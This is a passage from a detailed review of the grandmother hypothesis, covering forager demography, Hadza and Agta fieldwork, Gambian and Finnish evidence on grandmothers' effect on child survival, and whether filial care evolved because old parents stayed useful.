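# The grandmother hypothesis and care for parents who remain useful to their children

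## Why life after childbearing needs explaining

The grandmother hypothesis, an idea from evolutionary biology and anthropology, is that humans evolved a long post-reproductive life (the years after an animal's last possible birth) because older women's help left them with more surviving descendants. A grandmother who digs up roots for a weaned child may keep that child alive, or free her daughter to have the next baby sooner, and her grandchildren inherit whatever kept her strong at sixty. A second idea builds on this one. Grown children often feed, protect and nurse their old parents, and they may have evolved to do so partly because those parents were still useful to them.

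Both ideas start from a difficulty in the theory of ageing. Natural selection soon removes a mutation that kills its carriers at twenty, because they die before having most of their children. But a mutation that kills women at seventy, decades after their last birth, doesn't reduce the number of children they have, so it can spread by chance. The American biologist George Williams set out this reasoning in 1957, and the British biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed it mathematically in 1966. In Hamilton's calculation, the force of selection, which is how strongly natural selection acts on survival or fertility at a given age, falls to zero when reproduction ends. Bodies should then fail at about the age of the last birth, an expectation biologists nicknamed the Wall of Death.

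Organisms do not necessarily die when their fertility ends. Levitis, Burger and Lackey (2013), in *The Human Post-fertile Lifespan in Comparative Evolutionary Context*, point out that yeast, nematode worms, fruit flies and guppies all outlive their fertility in the laboratory, and that some females have done so in each of the 66 primate species most common in zoos. This happens because few genes act at only one age. Most of what keeps a woman alive at thirty still works at fifty, whether or not selection still favours survival at that age. So a few females living past their fertile years need no special explanation. Humans are unusual because so many women live past theirs.

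### Short average lives and plenty of old people

Many readers will doubt that many women lived past childbearing before modern medicine. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, compiled recorded deaths from five foraging peoples with little or no access to modern medicine: the Hadza of Tanzania, the !Kung of southern Africa, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Agta of the Philippines. Life expectancy at birth ran from 21 to 37 years, but this does not mean that most people died in their twenties and thirties.

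On average, 57 percent of children reached 15, 64 percent of those reached 45, and those who reached 45 lived another 20.7 years. For illustration, we can take 100 newborns with those chances and assume that those who die before 15 do so at 3 on average, and those who die between 15 and 45 do so at 30.

| Fate of 100 newborns | Number | Average age at death | Total years lived |
|---|---|---|---|
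| Die before 15 | 43 | 3 | 129 |
| Die between 15 and 45 | 21 | 30 | 630 |
| Live past 45 | 36 | 65.7 | 2,365 |
| All | 100 | 31.2 | 3,124 |

Life expectancy at birth is 31, but nearly two thirds of those who grow up live past 45, and those who do die at about 66 on average. Deaths in childhood pull life expectancy down to an age at which relatively few people die. Across the small-scale populations with good enough records, Gurven and Kaplan put the most common age at adult death at about 72. The pattern was the same in France in 1850, where life expectancy was 39, but Hawkes (2003) notes in *Grandmothers and the Evolution of Human Longevity* that 72 percent of the girls who reached adulthood lived past 45.

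The share of old people in a living population depends far more on birth rates than on death rates. In *Human Age Structures, Paleodemography, and the Grandmother Hypothesis*, Hawkes and Blurton Jones illustrate this with standard demographic models. At a fixed birth rate, a threefold difference in life expectancy changes a population's mean age by less than four years, while each doubling of fertility lowers it by about ten. In their reconstructions, a third of adult !Kung women, 39 percent of adult Ache women and 40.7 percent of Hadza adults were past 45. Population growth lowers these shares because each new generation is larger than the last. Hawkes's *How grandmother effects plus individual variation in frailty shape fertility and mortality* gives the share among adult Hadza women as 32 percent at their actual growth rate of 1.3 percent a year.

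Some archaeologists have inferred from skeletons that prehistoric populations were much younger. A reconstruction from the bones at Libben, a prehistoric cemetery in Ohio, puts only 2.9 percent of adults past childbearing age. Hawkes and Blurton Jones reject this reconstruction because cemetery samples commonly miss infants and researchers misjudge the ages of adult bones. They also object that the Libben figures would give a human village almost exactly the age structure of a chimpanzee community, with hardly anyone to help feed the young.

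A more serious worry is that recent foragers may have died less violently than ancient ones. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* reports comparatively high death rates, with many killings, and proposes that these may represent Paleolithic conditions better than the usual examples do. But even in Gurven and Kaplan's figures for the Hiwi, just over half of those who reached 15 also reached 45, and could then expect to live about 18 more years. If the Hiwi are the better guide, grandmothers were scarcer than the averages imply, but still common.

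### Forager women and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are the natural comparison because they are among our closest living relatives, and women and female chimpanzees both have their last births by about 45. The first four rows below are from Gurven and Kaplan and cover both sexes. The last row is from Levitis and colleagues, and its forager range covers the !Kung, Ache and Hadza.

| | Hunter-gatherers | Wild chimpanzees | Captive chimpanzees |
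|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 21–37 | 13 | 26 |
| Newborns who reach 15 | 57% | 37% | 64% |
| Newborns who reach 45 | 36% | 3% | 20% |
| Further years expected at 45 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Share of adult female years lived after fertility | 0.43–0.48 | 0.018 | 0.22 |

Even in good conditions, chimpanzees do not live as long as humans. In captivity, with keepers, vets and no predators, young chimpanzees survive somewhat better than forager children, yet only a fifth of captive chimpanzees reach 45, and those that do can expect to live seven more years. Observers describe wild chimpanzees as frail by their mid-thirties, whereas Hawkes and Blurton Jones report that the strength of foraging women shows no marked decline until well into their sixties.

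The measure in the last row is post-reproductive representation, or PrR, which Levitis and Lackey (2011), in *A measure for describing and comparing post-reproductive lifespan as a population trait*, introduced. Let B be the age by which a generation of females has had 5 percent of its births, and M the age by which it has had 95 percent. Add up all the years that the generation lives after each of these ages, and divide:

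PrR = (years lived after M) / (years lived after B)

This equals the proportion of adults who survive to M, multiplied by the ratio of remaining life expectancy at M to remaining life expectancy at B. For the 100 imaginary newborns, with B at 15 and M at 45, it is 745 years out of 2,140, or about 35 percent. Real forager values are higher, partly because M falls between 42 and 44 in these groups.

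Older measures captured only how long a female could live after her last birth, which can mislead badly. Among semi-wild Japanese macaques, a female who reaches the end of her fertility lives about three more years, half as long as she lived before breeding. But only 6 percent of those born get that far, and PrR is about 0.05. Levitis and colleagues accept post-reproductive life as an evolved stage only where PrR exceeds chance across the full range of conditions a species lives in. Chimpanzees meet this standard in zoos but not in the wild. Women meet it everywhere, including on the slave plantations of Trinidad, where PrR was 0.315 despite death rates that no population could have sustained for long.

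Much of the disagreement over whether humans are special depends on this choice of measure. *Female post-reproductive lifespan*, a 2004 survey of 42 mammal species, concluded that life after reproduction is widespread among mammals. *Postreproductive lifespans are rare in mammals* applied PrR to 52 wild populations to distinguish real post-reproductive life stages from the occasional long-lived individual, and found such stages to be rare.

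Several toothed whales also have a substantial post-reproductive life, as do the chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda. *Analyses of ovarian activity reveal repeated evolution of post-reproductive lifespans* gives belugas a PrR of 0.27. *Post-reproductive lifespan in wild mountain gorillas* classed 7 of 25 adult females as post-reproductive because more than 7.7 years had passed since their last birth. This count of individuals in four groups can't be converted into PrR, but it is a reason to be careful about calling the trait uniquely human among the apes.

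### Three questions that are easily run together

Why fertility ends in midlife, why life continues afterwards, and why grown children support old parents are three separate questions. An answer to one can be right while the others remain open. The grandmother hypothesis has sometimes been offered as an answer to the first question and sometimes to the second.

Williams looked at fertility and suggested that a woman whose strength was failing in her late forties may have done better to look after the children she already had than to go on having more. On this account, people already lived long lives, and early menopause evolved later. Hamilton looked instead at human death rates, which rise gently through the forties and fifties with no jump at menopause. From this he inferred "a special value of the old woman as a mother or grandmother" over a long ancestral period.

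Between 1989 and 1998 the anthropologists Kristen Hawkes, James O'Connell and Nicholas Blurton Jones, who had watched Hadza women past menopause dig tubers for their families, developed the version that most researchers now discuss. It reverses Williams's account. If women and chimpanzees lose fertility at the same age, that age was probably inherited from a common ancestor, and long life is the newer trait. They argued that as Africa dried between two and three million years ago, families came to depend on foods too hard for small children to dig up or process. Older females with no infant of their own could feed weaned grandchildren, and the more vigorous of these females left more grandchildren. *A Theory for the Origin of Human Menopause* (Takahashi, Singh and Stone, 2017) reproduces a definition that calls these the "old" and "new" grandmother hypotheses, with menopause as the adaptation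 in the old one and a by-product in the new.

The shared age still leaves open why women's fertile years did not lengthen along with their lives. Elephants give birth in their sixties, and researchers have found pregnant fin whales in their eighties, so mammalian eggs can evidently last longer than women's do. Hawkes's answer is that a grandmother with a baby of her own would have less help to give.

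The calculation also depends on which question one asks. Biologists measure the effect of such help by inclusive fitness, which is an individual's genetic success through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a given gene through recent common descent. It is one half between parent and child and one quarter between grandparent and grandchild. A woman who gives up one baby therefore needs more than two extra grandchildren to increase her inclusive fitness. Takahashi and colleagues regard this requirement as the hardest problem for the hypothesis.

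However, only a woman who could still have had a baby gives up a birth by helping with grandchildren. If her fertility is over anyway, living another year doesn't reduce the number of children she has, and even one extra grandchild is a gain. She may have had fewer children when she was young, though, because a body built to last leaves less energy for bearing them. Hawkes's version of the hypothesis relies on help from older women to make up for that loss.

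### Why feed a parent who will have no more children

Neither version explains filial care, the food, protection, nursing or other support that grown children give their parents. In the grandmother hypothesis, help goes from old to young. Hawkes acknowledges that younger kin sometimes help elders survive, but argues that evolutionary theory predicts help will generally go from older to younger kin.

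Suppose a woman has one spare basket of food, an ailing mother and a small son. She is related to each of them by one half. Her son may have children some day, but her mother will have no more, so food that merely keeps her mother alive adds nothing to the woman's inclusive fitness. Selection should therefore favour feeding the son.

Feeding an older mother has a greater evolutionary benefit if she then helps her children and grandchildren. The return explanation is that care for parents evolved partly because supported parents gave this help. It depends on several steps, each of which could fail.

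1. A parent past childbearing helps her grown children, for instance by gathering food or minding infants.
2. Her help raises the number of descendants who survive.
3. Support from her children keeps her alive or able to work for longer than she would otherwise manage, and so prolongs the help.
4. The descendants gained outweigh those lost through the cost of the support. Children disposed to support their parents then leave more descendants than children who are not, and if the disposition is heritable it spreads.

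The grandmother hypothesis requires only that grandmothers help and that their help improves their grandchildren's survival. Even conclusive proof of it would not support the return explanation of filial care, since a hardy old woman who feeds herself and two grandchildren may need nothing from her daughter. Filial care might also have arisen in some other way, such as from a childhood attachment that lasts into adulthood.

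The chain is also an account of evolutionary causes, which explain why a disposition spread among ancestors. Immediate causes, such as affection, duty, habit or fear of what the neighbours will say, move an individual to act on it now. A man who sits up all night with his dying father is not doing it to get childcare. The return explanation does not require that motive, and his tenderness is not evidence against the explanation. Similarly, if a survey finds that people today give more to parents who mind the grandchildren, that may reflect gratitude or a bargain, and it does not by itself show how selection acted in the Pleistocene.

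The four links in the chain do not determine whether people evolved to stay devoted to parents who can no longer help at all. Gurven and Kaplan have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that many people in these societies work vigorously through their sixties and that few can do much in their seventies, when most who have lived that long soon die. If ancestral lives were similar, a daughter could expect many years of help from a mother past fifty and comparatively few years in which her mother only needed care. Lasting devotion to one's parents could then have given almost the same evolutionary advantage as devotion that ended when they stopped working.

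## How an old woman's foraging feeds her grandchildren

The return explanation works only if old parents have something to give. In the version of the grandmother hypothesis that came from fieldwork with the Hadza, an old woman gives food, which matters because small children can get so little of their families' staple foods by themselves.

### From buried tubers to the next baby

Young chimpanzees feed themselves once they stop suckling, so their mothers must live where youngsters can pick food. Human mothers go on feeding their children for years after weaning, so they can live on foods that small children can't obtain. The Hadza rely year-round on a wild plant's large, deeply buried root. An adult can dig up enough to share, but young children lack the strength. Hawkes argues that such plants became more important as Africa dried, because storing nutrients underground, or inside a hard-cased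 nut or seed, helps a plant survive a long dry season.

A child who lives on these foods needs an adult to provide them, but that adult doesn't have to be his mother. Suppose a woman with a three-year-old has a new baby. Producing milk takes about 600 kilocalories a day, so she has to eat more of what she digs. She probably also digs more slowly with a baby to carry and feed. The three-year-old therefore gets less from her, and he is too young to make up the difference himself. A mother with no help would do better to nurse each child longer and delay the next pregnancy. If an older woman feeds the three-year-old, his mother can wean him early and have another baby sooner without putting him at greater risk. When the helper is the mother's own mother, she gains grandchildren through more frequent births, better survival, or both.

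The primatologist Takayoshi Kano objected that a teenage daughter could do this job just as well. He pointed out that in most species with helpers, the young help their elders breed, and that a girl who feeds her little brother also gets practice for motherhood. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones replied that young mothers don't yet have teenage daughters. Fathers are the other obvious candidates, but researchers have long disputed whether hunters mainly feed their own families.

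Primate species that mature later usually give birth less often, but women have babies faster than humans' late maturity would predict. Hawkes cites an analysis of 16 primate species in which the human birth rate was above the predicted range. Grandmothers' help with weaned children would produce this pattern, but so would help from fathers, sisters or anyone else.

### Old women at work among the Hadza

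The main evidence that grandmothers fill the gap comes from *Hadza Women's Time Allocation, Offspring Provisioning, and the Evolution of Long Postmenopausal Life Spans* (Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones, 1997). About 750 Hadza then lived in dry hill country near Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. From September 1985 to July 1986, Hawkes and O'Connell lived in a series of five camps with a changing group of 35 to 75 Hadza, who ate almost nothing but wild food. The two researchers followed some foragers on day trips and logged who left camp and who came back. Several times a day they also walked through camp and noted what each person was doing. From about 1,700 of these rounds they worked out 243 time budgets for 90 people, one for each season in which a person had stayed long enough. They also weighed people from time to time, on a bathroom scale until January and on a more accurate one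 after that.

| | Hours a week getting food | Hours a week on all the work recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Girls from weaning to 5 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| Girls 6–13 | 18.3 | 36.5 |
| Adolescent girls | 27.8 | 42.5 |
| Women of childbearing age | 27.6 | 44.9 |
| Women past menopause | 36.8 | 49.7 |
| Adult men | 28.9 | 44.3 |

Women past menopause spent a third more time getting food than women of childbearing age, and most of the extra time went into digging tubers. Time spent getting food includes walking, eating, resting and minding children while away from camp, so the women dug for less than the 37 hours a week recorded. The figures come from 18 women of childbearing age and nine past menopause.

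To estimate food from hours worked, Hawkes and colleagues assumed that women who dug in the same place brought home similar amounts per hour. The anthropologist Raymond Hames questioned this, since some women may know better where to find big tubers. Hawkes and colleagues replied with measurements they had published in 1989, in which women past menopause gathered about as much per hour as women of childbearing age. So older women worked longer and, as far as anyone had measured, no less productively. However, the same measurements showed no difference between nursing women and other women of childbearing age, although the mechanism assumes that a baby slows its mother down. Hawkes and colleagues thought their sample had been too small to detect the difference.

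Nursing mothers did not forage for fewer hours on average than other mothers. Hawkes and colleagues found a difference only when they took account of the baby's age. Nursing mothers foraged longer as their babies grew, with a correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their older helpers foraged longest when the baby was youngest, with a correlation of −0.77. Both patterns remained after adjustment for the two seasons in which women foraged longest. They rest on only 14 and 15 time budgets, but they are good evidence that older women foraged longer when younger mothers were foraging less.

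It is harder to tell whether this work helped the children gain weight. Children lost a kilogram on average at the end of the dry season and gained two kilograms when the rains came, and these two seasons account for 81 percent of the variation in their weight changes. Berries also ripened with the rains, and women and children made long trips to pick them. Women's foraging and children's weight would therefore have risen together even if grandmothers' work had made no difference.

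Hawkes and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with this. In one, they removed the effect of the two extreme seasons directly. In the other, they left the seasons in and adjusted for the child's foraging time when analysing mothers, and for both the child's and the mother's when analysing grandmothers. The table gives the correlation between each woman's foraging time and the weight changes of weaned children, with the number of weight changes in brackets.

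| Whose foraging time | Adjusted for season | Adjusted for others' foraging time |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who were not nursing | 0.66 (6) | 0.68 (7) |
| Nursing mothers | 0.01 (25) | 0.35 (26) |
| Grandmothers helping nursing mothers | 0.00 (25) | 0.51 (25) |

The correlation between grandmothers' foraging and children's weight depends entirely on whether the analysis adjusts for season. Hawkes and colleagues argue that the adjustment is too severe because children may gain weight in a good season partly because the women forage more, and adjusting for season removes that real effect. They could be right, but it's just as possible that ripe berries led the women to forage more and also made the children gain weight. The correlation between children's own foraging time and their weight also disappeared after the seasonal adjustment. Hawkes and colleagues accepted that this correlation might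 be spurious, and the same caution should apply to the one for grandmothers.

In a comment published with the study, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Kim Hill suggested checking whether children also gained weight when an old woman unrelated to them worked harder. If they did, the season would be the more likely cause. Hawkes and colleagues did not address this suggestion in their reply.

The same few people also supplied many of the time budgets. Hawkes and colleagues treated these as independent, while acknowledging that this could bias the results. One hardworking grandmother with a fast-growing grandson might change a correlation a lot. An observational study this small can show that old women were productive and that their work patterns fit the hypothesis, but it can't give a trustworthy estimate of how much they added to a child's food or weight.

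This research did not measure whether extra food led to extra births. Gurven and Hill complained that nobody had yet shown that a grandmother's foraging shortened the interval between her daughter's babies. A year in camp is too short to find out. Tracking births and deaths takes records as long as those of Blurton Jones, who kept taking censuses of the Hadza until 2000, as he recounts in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography*.

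### Which relatives the older women helped

Hawkes and colleagues used the word "grandmother" for any senior woman who consistently fed and looked after a younger woman's children. Of the eight grandmothers in their sample, only two were helping their own childbearing daughters. Two were helping a sister's daughter, two a son's wife, one a granddaughter, and one a more distant relative. Old women who helped nobody were rare. Only four of the 29 time budgets for women past menopause came from women who weren't helping a nursing relative, and three of those four came from one woman who had never had children.

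Hawkes and colleagues think this variety strengthens the hypothesis, though it weakens the simple picture of a mother helping her daughter. An old woman has more to gain from staying alive if she can choose whom to help. She may have no living daughter, or a daughter with no baby to nurse. A niece's baby is half as closely related to her as a daughter's, but if the niece is nursing and the daughter isn't, giving the niece her tubers may still do more good.

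Help from other older relatives also makes the benefit difficult to measure. Researchers often compare women whose mothers are alive with women whose mothers have died. But every nursing woman in the Hadza camps had an older helper, so a woman without a mother could still get help from an aunt or a grandmother, and the comparison would underestimate what older women contribute. Hawkes and Coxworth (2015) make the same point in *Grandmothers and the Evolution of Human Sociality* about grandmothers who move to wherever they are most needed.

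The argument is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away any weak result. Researchers can test it by counting all the older women who help a mother, related or not, and checking whether mothers with more of this help do better.

### The Ache and the Hiwi

A woman can feed her grandchildren only if she is alive and living near them. Hill and Hurtado (2009), in *Cooperative breeding in South American hunter–gatherers*, observed that no study had yet detailed how food flows between people of different ages and sexes. Among the Ache and the Hiwi, old women provided little food to their families, partly because few younger women had a mother nearby. Deaths and frequent moves left only about 10 percent of women in their thirties living with their mothers, according to the summary by Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) in *Demography of grandmothering*.

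If ancestral families were like this, most women with several children to feed could not have relied on their mothers. But the figure excludes aunts and other older relatives, and counting only mothers would have missed six of the eight Hadza helpers. It also leaves out women in their teens and twenties, whose mothers are younger and more likely to be alive.

The Mardu of Australia's Western Desert were very different, which shows that foragers don't always scatter. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* describes research by Brooke Scelza and Rebecca Bliege Bird, who found that half of married Mardu women between 14 and 40 had a mother in the same group. The two groups' age ranges differ, so we can't say that Mardu women were five times as likely to have their mothers with them. Older women moved to be near daughters of childbearing age, especially daughters who had no senior co-wife to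 advise them.

How much a grandmother's foraging helps also depends on who supplies the food. In measurements from the 1980s, Ache men provided more than 85 percent of the calories in the group's diet. Ache women forage less when they have a new baby, but because most of the food comes from men, a weaned child loses little and a grandmother has less to make up. Hawkes and colleagues therefore predict that grandmothers matter most where hunters bring in little meat, and least where men supply most of the food.

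The Ache fit this prediction but don't count as a successful test of it, because Hawkes and colleagues already knew about them when they made the prediction. The prediction also makes the hypothesis depend on what ancestral humans ate. In his comment on the Hadza study, Hames concluded that if our ancestors had lived like the Ache, being a hardworking grandmother would have brought little advantage.

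### Grandmothers among the Agta

Page and her colleagues studied the Agta of northeastern Luzon in the Philippines, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering, with some farming, trade and paid work. In 2014 they watched 78 children under six in ten camps. Two researchers observed each child for a total of nine hours over several days, and recorded every 20 seconds what the child was doing, who was within three metres and who was looking after the child.

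Grandmothers did very little of the childcare, mainly because so many were dead or living elsewhere. Infants under two received 3 percent of their care from their mother's mother and 0.3 percent from their father's mother. For children between two and five, the figures were 1.9 and 0.3 percent.

| Share of the 78 children | Mother's mother | Father's mother |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother alive | 55% | 44% |
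| Living in the same camp | 32% | 14% |
| Received any care from her | 28% | 10% |

Nearly nine in ten children who lived in the same camp as their maternal grandmother received some care from her. When grandmothers helped, they often fed or washed the child, as a mother would. The average of 3 percent therefore combines many infants who received no care from a grandmother with a few who received a lot.

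Page and colleagues also worked out how long an Agta woman is free to help. She has her last baby at about 41, and children need a lot of care until they are about 11, so she is about 52 when her youngest no longer needs as much. A woman who reaches 45 can expect to live another 14 years, to 59, and after that age the risk of illness and death is high. This leaves a "helping window" of seven years.

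The 14 years come from an older study of neighbouring Agta, because the researchers' own stay was too short to calculate death rates. Gurven and Kaplan found an average of 20.7 years across five foraging peoples, and using that figure instead doubles the window to nearly 14 years. The estimate also assumes that women hardly help while they still have young children of their own, which was not true of the 29 grandmothers in the study.

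| Age of grandmother | Under 52 | 52–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Her own children under 11 (average) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Her grandchildren under 11 (average) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| Share of observations in which she cared for a given grandchild | 17.7% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| Observations of care for all her grandchildren together (average) | 338 | 298 | 11 |

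Women under 52 did slightly more childcare for their grandchildren in total than women in the supposed window, even though most of the younger women were still bringing up their own children. Each grandchild's share halved in the women's fifties because there were more grandchildren to look after. Total care dropped only after 60. The drop was very large, though its exact size is uncertain because the oldest group had only six women.

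A statistical model that accounted for the grandmother's age gave similar results. Each extra child of her own under 11 was associated with about 21 percent less care for any one grandchild, and each extra grandchild under two with about 35 percent less. The estimate for her own children is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from about 50 percent less care to a third more. The evidence that grandchildren compete with one another for her care is stronger.

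A grandmother who gives less care to each grandchild may still achieve as much. Page and colleagues suggest that she may concentrate on the daughter who needs her most. Women with several grandchildren under two were more likely to give a particular grandchild no care at all, as we would expect if they lived with one family and didn't help the others. If the family a grandmother lived with needed help, a few years of it could still add to the number of her descendants.

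The study measured only childcare. A grandmother who spent the day getting food for the family would not have been recorded, because she would have been more than three metres from the child. Counting only childcare could therefore understate how much grandmothers help. Page and colleagues cite a 2008 study of the Hadza as one in which grandmothers did little childcare, yet older Hadza women spent more hours foraging than any other group of women. The Agta results cast doubt on grandmothers as regular childminders, but leave open whether they are important providers of food.

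The amount of childcare Agta women provide drops sharply after 60. If they also bring in little food at that age, a daughter who keeps her mother alive gets very little help in return.

### Judging which foragers resemble our ancestors

Page and colleagues regard the Agta as an especially restricted case, with early deaths, large families and grandmothers who are still bringing up children of their own. Across foraging societies, grandmothers provide 2 to 21 percent of the childcare not done by the mother, and their share varies more than that of any other kind of helper. BaYaka grandmothers in the Congo do four times as much direct childcare as Agta grandmothers. Page and colleagues attribute this to Agta women having more children and continuing to have them until later in life.

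At the birth rates of 2014, an Agta woman would have 7.7 children, and even with the heavy child mortality that Page and colleagues report, more than four of them would live to 15, enough to double a population in each generation. Humans can't have multiplied at this rate for long, so over most of prehistory the average woman must have raised only about two children to adulthood and had about four grandchildren who grew up. Agta women over 60 have nearly 12 living grandchildren under 11. Competition among this many grandchildren must have been unusual in the past.

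This doesn't make the Hadza a better model, because their numbers were growing too. Something had to keep ancestral populations from growing, and how much help grandchildren got depends on what that was. If women had fewer babies, grandmothers had more time for each grandchild, but if more adults died young, there were fewer grandmothers. Skeletons could in principle help tell us which happened, but they are poor evidence of how many people reached old age, as the dispute over the Libben cemetery showed.

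Diet may be easier to reconstruct. The food mechanism requires that families lived mostly on foods that adults could gather and small children could not. Hawkes and colleagues hoped that chemical traces in fossil bones would eventually help link changes in diet to changes in how long humans took to grow up and how long they lived. For such evidence to count, we also need to know that diet has the predicted effect in living people. Researchers would have to measure the food and childcare that all older women provide, and the intervals between births, in several societies with different diets. If older women did more for mothers who depended on deep roots and hard nuts, even after allowing for how many older women were available, signs of such a diet in the past would be good evidence for hardworking grandmothers.

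Female chimpanzees and bonobos usually leave the group they were born in, so an old female rarely has a grown daughter nearby. If early humans lived the same way, a woman would have struggled to help her daughters. Hawkes and colleagues argued in the Hadza study that foods children can't manage would have given daughters a reason to stay. They pointed to the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, where chimpanzees depend on hard-shelled nuts for several months of the year and females are more sociable than elsewhere. Kano and fellow primatologist Toshisada Nishida doubted the argument in their comments on the study. Nishida objected that chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea also rely heavily on nuts, and that females there still move between groups. Hawkes and colleagues replied that nobody had yet documented how much of the Bossou diet consists of nuts.

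Living foragers don't follow the chimpanzee pattern. In the 32 hunter-gatherer societies that Walker et al. (2013) describe, adult brothers and sisters often live together, and neither men nor women are more likely overall to live with their parents. Walker et al. also mention Neanderthal DNA that may point to men staying and women leaving, but they call this evidence tentative. Similar tests on early human burials could show whether the women of a group were close relatives. Even if they were not, an old woman could have fed her son's children, as two of the eight Hadza helpers did.

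## Whether grandmothers raise their grandchildren's survival

Researchers among the Hadza and the Agta measured work, childcare and weight. Testing whether grandmothers also keep children alive requires comparing death rates, which takes far more children than a few forager camps contain. If a tenth of the 78 Agta children whom Page and colleagues observed had died in a year, the total would have been about eight deaths, too few to usefully compare children with and without a grandmother. A grandmother effect is a measured difference in grandchildren's survival or daughters' fertility that is due to a grandmother's presence or help. Most estimates of it come from farming villages with decades of birth and death records.

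### From parish registers to death rates

Lutheran priests in Finland recorded births, marriages and deaths, and from 1749 the law required it. Researchers link these entries into family trees to work out whether a child's grandmothers were alive in each year of the child's life, and in which parish they lived. In the Gambia, the medical researcher Ian McGregor set up a similar system in 1950. Literate villagers wrote down every birth and death in four villages, and McGregor returned for several months each year to examine people and trace those he had seen before.

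The researchers then divide each childhood into months or years and record, for each period, whether the child died and which relatives were living. A boy whose grandmother dies when he is three counts as having a grandmother until then and none afterwards. If the researchers instead sorted children by whether they ever lost a grandmother, those who had would look misleadingly hardy, because a child has to live until his grandmother's death to lose her.

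Sear, Steele and colleagues (2002), in *The effects of kin on child mortality in rural Gambia*, used a model of this form:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

The probability that a living child dies in the next period is h, so h / (1 − h) is the odds of death. The term a depends on the child's age. Each x is a fact about the child, such as whether the mother's mother is dead (1 if she is, 0 if not). The b in front of it is the difference that fact makes to the logarithm of the odds, after allowing for the other facts, which include sex, birth order, village and the mother's age. The term u, which is the same for all children of one mother, accounts for unrecorded reasons why some families lose more children than others.

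Researchers underestimate how useful grandmothers are if they count a grandmother who is alive but a day's walk away, or if they overlook other older women who help, such as the aunts who helped Hadza mothers.

### Toddlers in the Gambia and Finland

Sear, Mace and McGregor first analysed the Gambian records in *Maternal grandmothers improve the nutritional status and survival of children* (2000). Maternal grandmothers were the only relatives besides mothers whose presence improved children's nutrition. Children whose maternal grandmothers were alive also survived better. Young children were taller if their maternal grandmother had stopped having babies.

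The 2002 analysis covers 2,294 children who lived in the villages between 1950 and 1974, before a permanent clinic opened. Of these, 883 died before age five. The table gives the odds of death for a child whose relative had died, divided by the odds for a child whose relative was alive. A value above 1 means children without the relative were more likely to die.

| Relative who had died | Child aged 0–11 months | 12–23 months | 24–59 months |
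|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Father | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mother's mother | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Father's mother | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mother's father | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Father's father | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Only three of these values differ significantly from 1: those for mothers in the first and second years, and the 1.7 for maternal grandmothers in the second year. If 10 in 100 toddlers with a living maternal grandmother died during that year, about 16 in 100 would die without one. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 2.9, so the true difference could be very small or more than twice this large. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites this research for the claim that Gambian grandmothers seem to double a child's chances of survival. That claim is far too strong, since in this example a grandmother raises the number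 of survivors from 84 to 90, an increase of 7 percent.

In their children's second year, Gambian mothers weaned them, left them in the village while farming rice, and often became pregnant again. A grandmother's help could plausibly affect the children's survival at that age.

The Finnish evidence is from Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women*. They followed 5,815 children born between 1731 and 1890 to families from eight parishes. They counted a grandmother as present if she lived in the child's parish, and excluded children with a living grandmother elsewhere. For children between two and five, having a maternal grandmother aged 50 to 75 present multiplied the odds of surviving each year by 1.295 (95 percent interval 1.07 to 1.57). Paternal grandmothers made no difference at these ages. Neither grandmother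 improved survival in the first two years.

Chapman and colleagues describe this as a 29.5 percent higher chance of surviving from two to five, but the increase is in the odds of survival. The chance couldn't rise that much, because most children that age survived anyway, and raising 88 percent by 29.5 percent would give more than 100 percent. We can estimate the effect by assuming that 10 percent of children without a grandmother die in each of their first two years and 4 percent in each of the next three. Of 100 newborns, 28 would then die before five, close to the actual 30 percent in Finland between 1761 and 1870. Multiplying the odds of survival by 1.295 lowers the yearly death rate after the second birthday from 4 to 3.1 percent. About two more of the 100 children would then reach five, with an interval from about half a child to three.

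Chapman and Lummaa later extended the analysis to 27,204 children born between 1761 and 1980. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* (2024) again reports better survival among two- to five-year-olds with a living maternal grandmother before 1871, but no detectable benefit between 1871 and 1910 or afterwards. Over these three periods, the share of children who died before five fell from 30 percent to 19 percent and then to under 7 percent. The loss of the benefit would be expected if grandmothers had protected children from dangers that hygiene and medicine later removed. However, inherited good health would also make less difference once few children were dying, so the pattern doesn't prove that grandmothers' help was the cause. A small benefit would also be hard to detect after 1910 because so few children died. The families came from the same eight parishes as in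 the 2019 study, so the finding for the earlier period doesn't independently confirm that study's result.

The Gambian benefit appears in the child's second year and is gone by the third, whereas the Finnish benefit appears only from the third. Both teams connect the benefit with weaning. They may be right, since children could have been weaned at different ages in the two countries. But the idea is hard to refute if any age between one and five can count as the time around weaning. A proper test would need the age at which each child was weaned.

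### What other populations add

In *Who keeps children alive?*, Sear and Mace (2008) reviewed studies of 45 populations, most of which farmed and had little or no modern medicine. They counted how often each relative's presence was associated with better or worse child survival.

| Relative | Studies | Better survival | No clear effect | Worse survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
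| Mother's mother | 13 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Father's mother | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Father | 22 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Mother's father | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Father's father | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

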